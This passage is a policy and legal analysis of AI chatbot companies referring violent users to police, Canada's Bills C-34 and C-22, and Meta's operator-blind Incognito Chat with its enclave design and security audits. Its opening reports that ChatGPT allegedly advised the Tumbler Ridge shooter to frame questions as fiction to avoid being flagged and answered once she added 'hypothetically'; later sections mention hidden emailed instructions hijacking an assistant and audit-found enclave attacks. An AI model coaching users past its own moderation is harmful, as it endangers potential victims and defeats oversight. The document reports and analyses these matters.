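In September, The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarised a Mother Jones article about both accounts. OpenAI had reportedly banned the first because the user discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. On the second, ChatGPT allegedly advised her to present her questions as fiction so that she would "never get flagged again". It also reportedly refused to help with a scenario about attacking a college campus, then answered when she added the word "hypothetically". Mother Jones did not describe its sources, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to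 the article.

If this version of events is accurate, the June decision is harder to defend, because she had named a target. It also suggests that a ban without a referral can make things worse. She learned from the ban that someone was watching, and kept talking on a second account that the company didn't recognise as hers. She had learned to sound like a writer, so a reviewer who saw only that account might have taken her for one.

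The British Columbia government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people. When the province announced in July that it was planning legal action, its complaint was that OpenAI had not notified the police, according to *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Strickland, 2026). The access orders came only after the shooting, and the police have not complained about access. A spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) told The Canadian Press that every company that had received a request had complied.

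OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October. ChatGPT will give all users fewer details about past mass attacks, and will be more cautious if a user's recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence.

### Three other cases

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. OpenAI says that after the shooting it identified an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to the police. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into the company. He alleges that ChatGPT advised the suspect on guns and ammunition, and on when the campus would be busiest. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual replies that the suspect could have found elsewhere on the internet. If nobody at OpenAI noticed these chats before the shooting, as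 its account suggests, a duty to report what the company knew would not have helped. The company would have needed better filters, and questions about guns and busy hours are hard to filter because most people who ask them are harmless.

OpenAI's report to the FBI about a Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend is an example of a referral that worked. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, says that he began writing to ChatGPT about the break-up in March 2026 and soon made threats, including one to kill her by the end of the month. In May federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his ChatGPT messages. Officers visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of harassing messages he had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, with no prison sentence and no felony conviction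 on his record.

The woman in that case could show the officers what he was doing outside the chatbot, so they did not have to decide from the chat log alone whether he meant it. Many referrals will lack this kind of confirmation. The file contained his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, so an officer could see that he had rehearsed the crime repeatedly, but not whether the replies had calmed him down or encouraged him.

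Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* describes an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, another example of what is at stake when companies decide whether to refer a conversation. A user banned by mistake loses an account, but a mistaken referral could send armed officers to the home of someone who has never threatened anybody. Officers who expect to find a killer may be dangerous to that person.

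### Canada's Bill C-34 and other proposals

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) shows that the bill would not require AI companies to warn the police. Many Canadians had expected such a requirement after Tumbler Ridge. A regulated chatbot company would have to publish a "digital safety plan" with its criteria and procedures, "if any", for telling the police about content that suggests a risk of death or serious bodily harm. It would also have to publish statistics on the notifications it makes. A company with no procedure could apparently comply by saying so.

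The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could issue guidance on when services should contact law enforcement, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Guidance is weaker than a duty, but it could put more pressure on companies, because one that ignored it would struggle to defend that decision if a user later killed someone.

The bill requires a chatbot to break off if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, by McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues, traces this requirement to section 51. If Martin had lived in Canada under this law, the chatbot would have had to break off the conversation on Monday evening and offer him a helpline, but no provision would have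 obliged anyone to warn his former colleagues.

Bill C-34 also does not require companies to search generally for harmful content, though later regulations may require technology to prevent uploads of child abuse material. Its duties cover conversations with a chatbot but not private messages between people on social media. Offences such as defying an order of the Commission carry penalties of up to 5% of worldwide revenue or 20 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater.

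As of 5 December, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister, Marc Miller, says he is open to amendments, and the government has the votes to decide which ones pass. The committee has spent much of its time on a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and on the definition of hate speech. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), the law professor Geist criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations. Even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, setting up the regulator is expected to take 18 months, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

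In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to go further and change the Criminal Code so that AI companies face "a clear line to accountability". Her call is general and could cover both what a chatbot tells a user and what the company fails to pass on. The federal justice minister's office said the criminal law already applies equally to tech companies and others (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026). Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees that the Code needs no change. He thinks the duties in Bill C-34 would make cases against AI companies easier to argue.

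EU law already includes a duty to report, though people seldom mention it in this debate. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. The same law bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. Lawmakers wrote these rules for services that store what users post, and it is unclear how far they apply to chatbots.

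### Would a duty to report prevent attacks?

Tumbler Ridge is the best argument for a legal duty to report. A reviewer had the conversations, and OpenAI took them seriously enough to ban the user. If the law had required reporting at a slightly lower threshold than OpenAI's, the police might have gone to her home eight months before the attack. A statute would also apply to companies less careful than OpenAI, and it would take the decision away from executives who have a business to protect. But no one can say whether the police would have prevented the attack. A referral in June 2025 would have given them alarming conversations from a young person who had not yet attacked anyone.

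Most of a filter's alarms will be false, and human reviewers can catch many of these errors but not all, so the police will receive some false reports. For example, a new mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder might be terrified by unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby. She has no wish to act on them, and clinicians would recognise the symptom, but her messages might look frightening to a reviewer with ten minutes to assess them. A law that punishes missed warnings but not mistaken reports would encourage that reviewer to report her. The police would then have to open more files on people who had committed no crime, as German police already do because of reports from NCMEC.

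The mother might also stop asking for help, and so might people who really are dangerous. Some evidence for this comes from psychotherapy. Since the 1970s, many American states have required therapists to warn people whom a patient threatens. In a 2014 paper comparing states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory warning laws increased homicides by 5%, possibly because patients confided less or therapists avoided the subject. This is one study, and a chatbot is not a therapist, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

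If companies must report only what they know, they can reduce their legal risk by knowing less. A company could make its filters less sensitive, employ fewer reviewers or move to operator-blind chat. British Columbia's complaint against OpenAI rests on what the company had noticed and failed to pass on. The province's lawyers would have had a harder case against a company that had never monitored its users' chats.

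Experience with child abuse material suggests that companies won't necessarily act on this incentive. American law requires them to report what they find but not to search, and OpenAI still searches and reports on a large scale. Companies also have their own reasons to keep looking for spam, fraud and hacking. However, abuse images are illegal in themselves and often match a list of known images, so they are easy to find and reporting them takes little judgement. Threats of violence are harder to find and take more judgement to report, so some companies would probably look for them less.

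Requiring companies to search would remove the incentive but create a legal problem in the United States. If the government compels a private company to search, courts may treat the search as the government's own, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply. Defendants could ask judges to exclude the conversations that led to their arrest.

A narrow duty to report seems easier to defend than a broad one. It could apply only when a human reviewer has concluded that a user probably intends to kill or seriously injure someone, and it could protect companies that decide honestly, whether or not they report. It would probably have covered the Tumbler Ridge case under OpenAI's present criteria, though perhaps not under those of June 2025. But it would not help with attackers whom the filters miss, and companies could still stop monitoring conversations.

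### Volumes and error rates

Companies have published almost nothing that would help someone choosing a threshold judge how well the present ones work. OpenAI gave no breakdown of its 200 referrals, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline to compare them with. The number may have risen because OpenAI lowered its threshold, because its filters improved or because more people wrote about violence. It is unknown how many conversations the software flagged, how many a person read, and in how many of the 200 cases the police found a real danger.

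To learn how many referrals are mistaken, a company would need the police to tell it what happened after each one, and they may be unable to say. If officers visit a user and find no weapon, the user may have been harmless, or the officers may have arrived in time. To learn how many dangerous users the system misses, researchers would have to start from actual attacks and check whether the attacker had used a chatbot. That is especially hard when users delete their chats or use several services.

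OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027. The EU's temporary rules on scanning messages are a useful precedent because they require companies to publish figures on false alarms. Bill C-34 would make chatbot companies publish statistics on their notifications to the police, but Osler's summary of the bill mentions no requirement to say how many were unfounded.

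## Can a conversation with an AI be hidden from the company that runs it?

AI companies can monitor chats and refer users to the police because the conversations reach them in readable form. Ordinary end-to-end encryption can't prevent this, since a language model has to read the prompt and the larger models run on the company's own machines. Meta's solution is to keep the model in its data centre but prevent its own staff from accessing the part of the server where the model runs. In April 2025 it announced Private Processing, which would summarise WhatsApp messages "without Meta or WhatsApp having access to them" (*Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*, 2025). Christakis and Swire point out that questions put to Meta AI, the chatbot inside WhatsApp, still reached the company in readable form. Incognito Chat, which Meta launched in May 2026, runs chatbot conversations through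 Private Processing.

### How a message travels through Incognito Chat

Suppose Martin, the invented user who plans to attack his former workplace, opens Incognito Chat and asks when the shifts change at the warehouse. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes the route his question takes.

1. Martin's phone obtains an anonymous token from Meta. The token proves that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one.
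2. The phone asks for a connection to a secure enclave. It encrypts this request and sends it to a relay run by Fastly, an American internet company. Fastly can't read the request. It removes Martin's IP address, which could identify him, and forwards the rest to Meta.
3. Meta's gateway checks the token and picks one of many enclaves. Because Meta doesn't know whose request it is handling, it can't steer Martin to a particular machine.
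4. The enclave sends back an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. The server's processor, made by AMD, takes a fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs it with a key specific to that chip. The proof includes a random number that Martin's phone has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old one.
5. The phone verifies the signature. It also checks that Cloudflare, another American internet company, has recorded the software's fingerprints in a log that Meta cannot alter. If either check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.
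6. The phone and the enclave agree on a temporary key. The phone encrypts the question with it, and Meta's network carries text that only the enclave can decrypt.
7. Inside the enclave, the language model reads the question and writes an answer, which the enclave encrypts for Martin's phone.
8. The enclave keeps no copy. If Martin asks a second question, his phone has to send the whole conversation again. When he closes the app or locks his phone, the session ends and its context is gone, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

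The relay hides the user's identity, and the enclave hides their messages. The log makes it hard for Meta to change the software secretly. If engineers altered the software to copy conversations, its fingerprint would change, and phones would not connect until the new fingerprint was in the log, where researchers could notice it.

This secrecy has two exceptions. For some features, once the connection exists, messages travel directly to the enclave instead of through the relay, and Meta may then see the user's IP address, though not the content. The second exception is web search. This month's shift times wouldn't be in the model's training data, so the model might search for them. The enclave would send the search query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which would pass it on to a search engine. Meta limits each prompt to five queries of at most 100 characters, doesn't link them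 to the user's identity, and lets the user read them or switch searching off. Meta might therefore see that somebody wanted the shift times at this warehouse, but not that it was Martin. His next question, about getting a weapon past the entrance, would stay inside the enclave unless the model searched for that too.

### Is this end-to-end encryption?

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the intended recipient read a message, so whether Martin's question is end-to-end encrypted depends on who the recipient is. If it is the chatbot, the chatbot receives the message in the enclave, and the encryption is end-to-end. If it is Meta, which built the chatbot and offers it to him, then Meta has received the message and has only arranged for its staff not to see it.

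Christakis and Swire trace this way of posing the problem to Chelsea Komlo and Britta Hale, who study what they call "endness", and conclude that Incognito Chat is the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption but not the same thing. When Anna writes to Ben on WhatsApp, the key that opens her message is on a phone that Ben owns. Martin's message is opened on a computer that Meta owns, in a building that Meta controls. He has to rely on the chip, the software in the enclave, the manufacturer and the relay, none of which matters in the same way to Anna and Ben.

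The contrast is a little less sharp than this, because Anna and Ben also depend on Meta, which writes the WhatsApp app on both their phones. Meta could release an update that secretly copies their messages before encrypting them. But the update would have to run on devices Meta doesn't control, where anyone can analyze the app's code.

In December 2024, when Apple was the only company to have announced a system of this kind, Knodel and colleagues asked a related question, whether an AI assistant can process end-to-end encrypted messages without breaking the promise made to the people who wrote them. They concluded that using such messages to train a shared model is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. They recommended that other processing happen on the user's own device whenever possible. If the messages have to go elsewhere, nobody else should be able to see or use them without breaking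 the encryption, and the content should be used only to fulfil that user's request. They also wanted such features to be off until the user turns them on.

Private Processing arguably meets the conditions for processing elsewhere, as long as the enclave stays secure and nobody searches the web. Web search is harder to reconcile with the strict guarantee that outsiders learn nothing about the content. But many messaging apps that people call end-to-end encrypted also fail that standard. If Anna sends Ben a link and the app fetches a preview of the page, for example, another party may have to process the link.

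Consent is a bigger problem for Side Chat, a feature Meta has announced that would let Anna privately ask the chatbot about her conversation with Ben. Ben's messages would go to the enclave because Anna wanted help with them. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting can prevent this kind of use, but Ben has to know about it. The problem hardly arises in Incognito Chat, because the user is the only person who has written anything.

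Meta's engineers describe Private Processing more carefully than its marketers do. The launch announcement calls it "completely private", while Meta's white paper says it is for uses "where end-to-end encryption is not possible" and rests on different technology with different guarantees. "Operator-blind" is the better description because it specifies only which party can't read the text. The wording could matter legally because some laws, including the EU's temporary rules on scanning messages, now treat end-to-end encrypted services differently.

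### How strong is the protection?

Two security firms examined Private Processing for Meta in 2025. One of them, Trail of Bits, spent twelve weeks on it and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity, according to its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). The firm explained the most instructive problems in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

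One of them concerned a file of settings that the enclave loaded after the processor had taken its fingerprint of the software. A dishonest Meta employee could have used the file to make the enclave run extra code that, for example, sent every message to a secret server. Martin's phone would still have received a valid attestation, because the fingerprint didn't cover the file. Meta now restricts what the file may contain.

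Another problem was that attestations originally didn't include a random number from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into an enclave once and stole its attestation and keys could have set up a fake server anywhere and shown the old attestation to every phone that connected, indefinitely. Meta fixed this by adding the random number in step 4.

Before launch, Meta fixed sixteen of the problems completely and four partly. It deliberately left the other eight, which were minor or informational, and explained why. Christakis and Swire report that it had dealt with all eight high-severity problems. It is reassuring that outsiders found these mistakes before users depended on the system, but a well-funded team still made eight serious mistakes in a product whose whole purpose was to hide conversations from the company. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar ones.

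NCC Group, the second firm, spent 115 person-days reviewing the service that summarises messages. It read the source code and confirmed that the service stores nothing. It also noted that users remain anonymous only if Meta and Fastly, which runs the relay, don't collude. Fastly knows users' addresses and Meta can open the outer layer of their requests, so together they could work out who sent a request, although its contents would still be encrypted.

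NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) and the Trail of Bits review both date from August 2025, before Incognito Chat, and Meta has revised its white paper twice since March 2026. The reviews are good evidence about the foundations of Incognito Chat, but they don't cover everything Meta has built on those foundations.

Continuous checking by outsiders is supposed to fill that gap, but its record is weaker. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon looked at 40 sections of the Cloudflare log. TechRepublic reports that 30 were still at their first entry and ten had not been started. Yet Meta's white paper describes new versions of the enclave's basic software every week, each of which should add an entry. The finding casts doubt on whether the log was working as a safeguard at the time, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's conversations. Meta promises researchers the programs that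 run in the enclave, but withholds the language models and the system prompts (the standing instructions to a model). Outsiders can see from the log that Meta has changed an instruction, but not what the new instruction is.

Researchers have also repeatedly shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the hardware protections of commercial enclaves, sometimes by attaching equipment between the processor and its memory. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay by a writer who has reverse-engineered Nvidia's version of the technology, says manufacturers added these protections to existing chip designs and made compromises to keep the chips fast. It also says the companies publish too little for independent researchers to check the designs properly. Meta acknowledges some limits, including that the memory on the Nvidia chips it uses isn't encrypted and that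 it relies partly on the chips' packaging to keep intruders out.

Meta has better physical access to its own servers than anyone else, so physical attacks matter more here than for a bank that rents enclaves from a cloud company. Meta guards its data centres and restricts which processors users' phones will trust, but users can't check who enters the buildings. An insider who tampered with one server would get the conversations of whoever was assigned to it, but would have trouble targeting Martin, because the gateway assigns users to enclaves without knowing who they are.

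Cryptographers seem to largely accept the basic claim. Green (2026), in *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents*, believes that private processing "probably does what it says" in protecting conversations from the provider. He leaves open whether Apple's and Google's version would keep out a skilled foreign intelligence service. For Martin, this means that curious employees and routine monitoring won't expose him, and that Meta would have no conversation to hand over under an ordinary warrant. A company determined to break into its own system, or forced by a government to redesign it, would be a much greater danger.

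### What happens to safety work

Incognito Chat is still moderated, but Meta can't see the results. When Martin asks how to get a weapon past the entrance, the model may refuse because of its training, or a separate classifier that checks prompts and replies may block the exchange. Both run inside the enclave, and the refusal reaches Martin encrypted like any other reply. Meta also hides how much data passes between the model and its classifiers, since an observer could otherwise guess from it what a classifier had decided. Good Morning America's *Meta launches WhatsApp incognito mode to address privacy concerns* confirms that the product has safety features to keep the chatbot from answering questions on harmful topics.

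Other measures still work. The model can direct a suicidal user to a crisis line, and Christakis and Swire write that it can temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around its rules. But a block probably couldn't last beyond the session, because the enclave keeps no record afterwards and Meta doesn't know who was blocked. Martin could presumably lock his phone, start again and phrase the question differently, unless the app on his phone kept count. On an ordinary chatbot, repeated attempts would add to a record that a reviewer could see. A classifier in an enclave is no better than an ordinary chatbot's at recognising tricks like the "hypothetically" that reportedly worked for the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and nobody at the company finds out when one works.

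Users can still report part of a conversation, which sends that part to Meta in readable form. This is a valuable safeguard in a messaging app, where someone who receives a threat can report the sender. Martin is the only person in his conversation, so nobody else can report him, and he won't report himself, though he might report a wrong or offensive answer.

Meta therefore loses human review and police referral almost entirely. No reviewer can read Martin's plan on Tuesday morning and decide that it meets the threshold for calling the police. Meta also cannot search many chats for patterns with a tool like Anthropic's Clio, at least not in the usual way. This matters less for organised misuse than it may seem, because Incognito Chat handles only text, and a group that wants to run hundreds of fake accounts or attack computer networks would probably prefer a service with more powerful tools.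 The design is most likely to hide lone users with violent plans.

Private conversations also make it harder for a company to learn from its mistakes. Companies normally study real conversations to find out where their filters fail and where they refuse harmless requests. Christakis and Swire guess that Meta will rely instead on public and licensed text, artificial examples, and conversations that users choose to report. It might also train a model on people's phones and collect only the combined results. Meta can still study the tricks people try on its ordinary chatbot and use what it learns to update the private version. But people who expect trouble are more likely to choose the private version, so Meta will learn least about them.

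Incognito Chat also inconveniences honest users, because it forgets their earlier conversations. Someone who has spent weeks discussing an illness with an ordinary chatbot can rely on it to recall earlier symptoms and treatments, but in Incognito Chat she has to explain everything again each session. Meta could let her phone store this history and send it to the enclave when she needs it, much as the phone already does within a session, but the phone would then hold a detailed record that somebody could find.

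### Who else offers private AI?

Apple acted before Meta, announcing Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too demanding for the phone itself. The system ran entirely on Apple's own chips, deleted the data once the response reached the phone, and kept even Apple from seeing it. In June 2026 Apple announced that a more capable version of its assistant Siri would use Google's Gemini models, and extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's hardware. Green finds the details vague. Apple seems to rely mainly on Google's existing enclaves, adding its own layer to control which models run there.

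Google introduced its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones. Its regular Gemini chatbot does not offer the same protection, and human reviewers read some of those conversations. Meta's protection likewise applies only when a user chooses Incognito Chat.

Smaller companies have built chatbots around privacy. Confer, from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Signal, runs its models in secure enclaves. Another service, Venice, offers a similar mode. Bednar (2026) tested Venice's attestation in August and found that it proved less than "private inference" suggests (*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*). It didn't cover the model or the software that serves it. Part of the system assembled its code at start-up instead of running a fixed version that anyone could compare with the published one. The enclave might also have contained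 an administrator's login key without the attestation revealing it. Bednar still thought the attestation worth having, because an ordinary service gives its users much less evidence. But few customers could have done this test, and most will see only that the service is described as private.

The two companies whose chatbots feature most in disputes about police access have not gone as far. In November 2025, while resisting the demand for 20 million conversations, OpenAI wrote that its long-term plans included client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages, but it gave no date. Since the model would still have to read the messages, OpenAI would presumably need enclaves as well. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running models in enclaves to protect customers' data and prevent theft of the model, but it does not announce a private version of Claude. *Private AI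 clouds are the future of inference* says both companies are probably building such systems, but this is a guess.

Companies can also withdraw protection they have offered. Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram direct messages five days before it launched Incognito Chat. Meta said very few people had used the option, but some observers suspected the real reason was pressure from police and child-safety groups.

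A private chatbot becomes less private once it can act for its user. Green imagines an assistant arranging a dinner for six people. It reads the user's messages to check who is free, and those messages also reveal that one guest has an allergy and is having an affair. All of this can happen inside an enclave. But to find a restaurant, the assistant has to query a search engine or another chatbot, and the easiest way is to send all the information it has about the guests. Whoever runs that other service then learns things the enclave was supposed to protect. A stranger could also email the user hidden instructions that make the assistant reveal private data. Meta avoids most of this for now, because its private features share nothing with other people and its web searches are short. Those limits will be harder to keep as companies give private assistants more to do.

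### Models on the user's own device

Some AI models run entirely on a phone or laptop. The prompt never leaves the device, so the user needs no relay or attestation and doesn't have to trust a data centre. However, a phone can run only fairly small models, which give worse answers to difficult questions. A good laptop can run larger ones, but the most capable models need a data centre. Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it without a provider, which limits what a law aimed at providers can achieve.

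| | Ordinary chatbot | Temporary chat | Operator-blind chat | Model on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Company's server | Company's server | Secure enclave on a company's server | Phone or computer |
| Can the company read the conversation? | Yes | Yes | No, if the enclave works; web searches may leave it in plain text | No |
| What is left the next day? | The chat log | A copy at the company, for up to 30 days at OpenAI | Nothing on the server | Whatever the app has saved |
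| Can the company refer the user to the police? | Yes | Yes | Only if someone reports the chat | No |

The police can request little from a company when someone uses operator-blind chat or a model on their own device, but the two can leave very different evidence. If Martin had used a model on his laptop, officers who seized it might find the whole conversation, because many such programs save their history. His phone might show that he had used WhatsApp, but probably not what he asked in Incognito Chat, unless he had taken screenshots. WhatsApp can also keep reports of what its private features have processed, including the messages and replies, so that users can check it, but users have to turn this on and Martin would have had no reason to do so.

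## Would interception-capability laws cover AI chatbots, and what would compliance involve?

A government that wanted Meta to make Incognito Chat readable would first need a law that applies to chatbots. Legislators wrote most capability laws for companies that carry messages from one person to another, whereas a chatbot user writes to a machine. No court seems to have decided whether the American, European, British or Australian rules cover chatbots, so the answer depends on how each statute defines the services it regulates.

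### Do existing laws cover chatbots?

The American definition leaves the least doubt about whether chatbots are covered. CALEA exempts information services, which it defines as "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" and retrieving information. The exemption is settled law, and applying it to chatbots is an easy inference because they do nearly all of these things. The FCC extended CALEA to broadband, but it could hardly do the same for chatbots, because a chatbot is not a substitute for a telephone line. If an AI assistant calls a restaurant for its user, the police can already tap that call at the telephone company. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to require chatbot companies to be able to intercept conversations.

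American prosecutors have sometimes asked judges to order similar help without such a law. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. The same month a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help with another phone, partly because CALEA places no such duty on companies like Apple. A chatbot company could argue that CALEA places no such duty on it either.

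The EU leaves interception duties to its member states, but its rules on confidential messages and on scanning depend on the term "interpersonal communications service". The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 defines this as a service that lets a limited number of people exchange information directly and choose who receives it. When Martin, the invented user, writes to a chatbot, he is the only person in the conversation, so the chatbot probably falls outside the definition. This reading is less secure than the American one because the Code's preamble extends the definition to some communications with companies, as long as a human is involved on at least one side, and a government could argue that Martin is writing to Meta. A group chat where several people talk to each other and to a chatbot would be easier to classify, because it carries messages between people.

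Users have less protection if a chatbot falls outside the European definition. Messaging companies need a special exemption to scan private messages, but the chatbot's operator would only have to satisfy general data protection law to scan conversations.

The British definition is much wider. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a communication can pass "between a person and a thing", which describes a conversation with a chatbot well. The Home Office's published examples do not include chatbots, so applying the definition to them is also an inference, though a strong one. British notices can cover encryption that the company applied itself. Meta would struggle to deny applying it, since its app encrypts the question and its enclave encrypts the answer.

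Australia's 2018 Act covers providers of an "electronic service" that has at least one user in Australia. It defines such a service as one that delivers material to people over a network or lets them access it, which easily includes a chatbot. An Australian dispute would more likely concern the Act's ban on systemic weaknesses, which expressly covers anything that makes systemic methods of authentication or encryption less effective.

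### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada is close to adopting a capability law, Bill C-22 (the Lawful Access Act), that would clearly cover chatbots. Only voice telephone providers must now be able to intercept communications, under a licence condition from 1995, and other companies help voluntarily, according to the Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026). The government introduced the bill on 12 March 2026, and the Commons passed it on 18 June, according to the Parliament of Canada (2026). The government cut off debate to speed up its passage, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* (2026). Bill C-22 is separate from Bill C-34, the online safety bill.

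The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), as sent to the Senate, changes police powers to obtain data in Part 1 and sets out the capability duty in Part 2. It defines an "electronic service" as one that involves the "creation, recording, storage, processing, transmission" or reception of information by electronic means. The provider can be anywhere as long as it serves people in Canada. A chatbot creates and processes information every time it answers, so it is an electronic service on any ordinary reading. This includes operator-blind chat, because the definition does not depend on whether the provider can read the information.

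The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, told senators in November 2026 that the definition was "deliberately broad". Geist (2026) reports in *Surveillance By Design* that officials acknowledged using broader language than any comparable country they had examined, and that the bill could reach AI services. Asked about VPN companies, which hide their customers' internet addresses, the minister said the government did not immediately envisage extending the duties to other platforms but wanted "the ability to do that" as technology develops.

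Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2026), which officials wrote for the minister's appearance before MPs in May, list OpenAI with Apple and Meta among the foreign companies that Canadian police could approach under Part 1. With a judge's permission, police could ask such a company who a subscriber is or how messages were routed, but not what a user wrote.

A company does not have to build anything merely because the definition covers it. Cabinet can list classes of company as "core providers" and make regulations requiring them to develop ways of extracting information and giving it to investigators, and to install equipment for this. Anandasangaree told senators that the core providers were telephone, satellite and social media companies. OpenAI does not obviously belong to any of these groups. Meta counts as a social media company because it runs Facebook and Instagram,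 but whether its duties extended to Incognito Chat would depend on the wording of the regulations.

The minister can also issue an order to any single provider, core or not, for up to two years. He must first hear from the company and consider the benefit to investigations, the feasibility, the cost, and the effects on users, privacy and cybersecurity. The order is valid only if the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent reviewer of national security decisions, approves it. The company may not tell anyone that it has received an order unless the order or the minister allows this, but it can challenge the order in the Federal Court. A company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to 250,000 Canadian dollars, and each day counts as a separate violation, so the penalties for a full year could reach about 91 million dollars. Meta could survive a penalty of that size, but it would ruin a small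 privacy company.

*Lawful Access is back* (2026), a post on a Canadian privacy lawyer's blog, describes how a secret order could make Apple build the means to track every iPhone, Apple Watch and AirTag in real time. Police would still need a judge's authorisation to follow a particular person, but Apple would have changed everyone's devices. A similar order could require Meta to make it possible to copy every Incognito conversation, even if police only ever copied Martin's.

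### Records of who used the chatbot, and when

Regulations and ministerial orders can also require companies to keep metadata for up to six months. Metadata is information about a communication, such as its time, size and route. The bill excludes anything that would reveal content, web browsing history or social media activity, so the government could not use this power to make a company store what people tell a chatbot.

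A requirement to retain metadata could still damage the anonymity of a private chatbot. Senators tried to limit retention to data that companies already collect, but public safety officials objected that this "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation". *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) describes how the Senate committee rejected the limit and then, on a tied vote, refused to reconsider. A company could therefore have to create records that it had designed its service not to keep.

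Incognito Chat's users stay anonymous only as long as Meta and Fastly, which runs the relay, do not combine what they know. A retention rule covering both companies would create the records needed to identify anyone who had used the service in the past six months. The police still could not read Martin's questions, but they might learn that he had used the private chatbot on Monday evening and for how long. They could learn the same about every other user.

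### What the encryption safeguards protect

The bill contains two safeguards for encryption. The first is a decryption clause almost identical to CALEA's. A company does not have to decrypt what its customers have encrypted unless it supplied the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt". This protects WhatsApp messages well, because only the recipient's phone has the key.

The clause fits an enclave much less well. The key to Martin's question is in the memory of a computer that Meta owns. Meta would say that it does not possess the key because it designed the machine so that nobody can extract the key. A government lawyer could reply that Meta doesn't need to decrypt anything, because the enclave already decrypts every question to answer it and Meta only has to copy the result. The clause also covers only information that a customer has encrypted, so it may not cover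 the answers, which Meta's enclave encrypts. These arguments are untested, but the clause could leave a private chatbot largely unprotected even though it works for messages.

The second safeguard excuses a company from any requirement that would force it to introduce a "systemic vulnerability" or stop it from fixing one. The Commons text defines this as a weakness in a service's authentication, encryption or similar protections that creates a credible risk of someone accessing secure information without the right to do so. Attestation should qualify as a protection, since it authenticates the server to the user's phone. The Commons text also required the risk to be "based on recognized international technical standards". The Senate committee removed that condition and extended the definition to the alteration of data.

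However, the definition still excludes a risk that relates only to people who are subject to a warrant or similar order. In *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, Geist (2026) argues that this leaves room for the government to order companies to build access into their systems. That access would have to be part of everyone's service. The government can answer that if this endangers other users, the risk no longer relates "only" to the target and the company is excused. Much therefore depends on whether a court considers the people whose conversations the police intend to read or everyone whom a misused system could expose.

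It is also unclear who decides this in practice. According to Public Safety Canada, a company does not have to comply if it concludes that doing so would create such a weakness. But if the government disagrees, the company risks penalties until a court settles the matter. In his speech *Bill C-22*, Senator Yuen Pau Woo asked why Parliament should rely on companies to refuse unsafe requirements instead of forbidding the government to impose them. He also asked who would have to reassess a system that experts had judged safe if a more capable AI later found a way into it. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, wanted the bill to explain how a company invokes the exemption.

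### The case for the bill and the case against

The government says Part 2 gives nobody a new power to intercept communications. Police and the intelligence service, CSIS, would still need the warrants and orders they need today, and the bill would ensure that companies can carry them out. The minister's notes describe a missing 16-year-old girl who made an emergency call. Her telephone company could identify the tower that handled the call but not the phone's last location, because no law required it to have that ability. The notes also describe a case in which CSIS had a warrant to track a suspect's phone but the company couldn't do it, so officers had to follow the suspect in person, at greater cost and risk.

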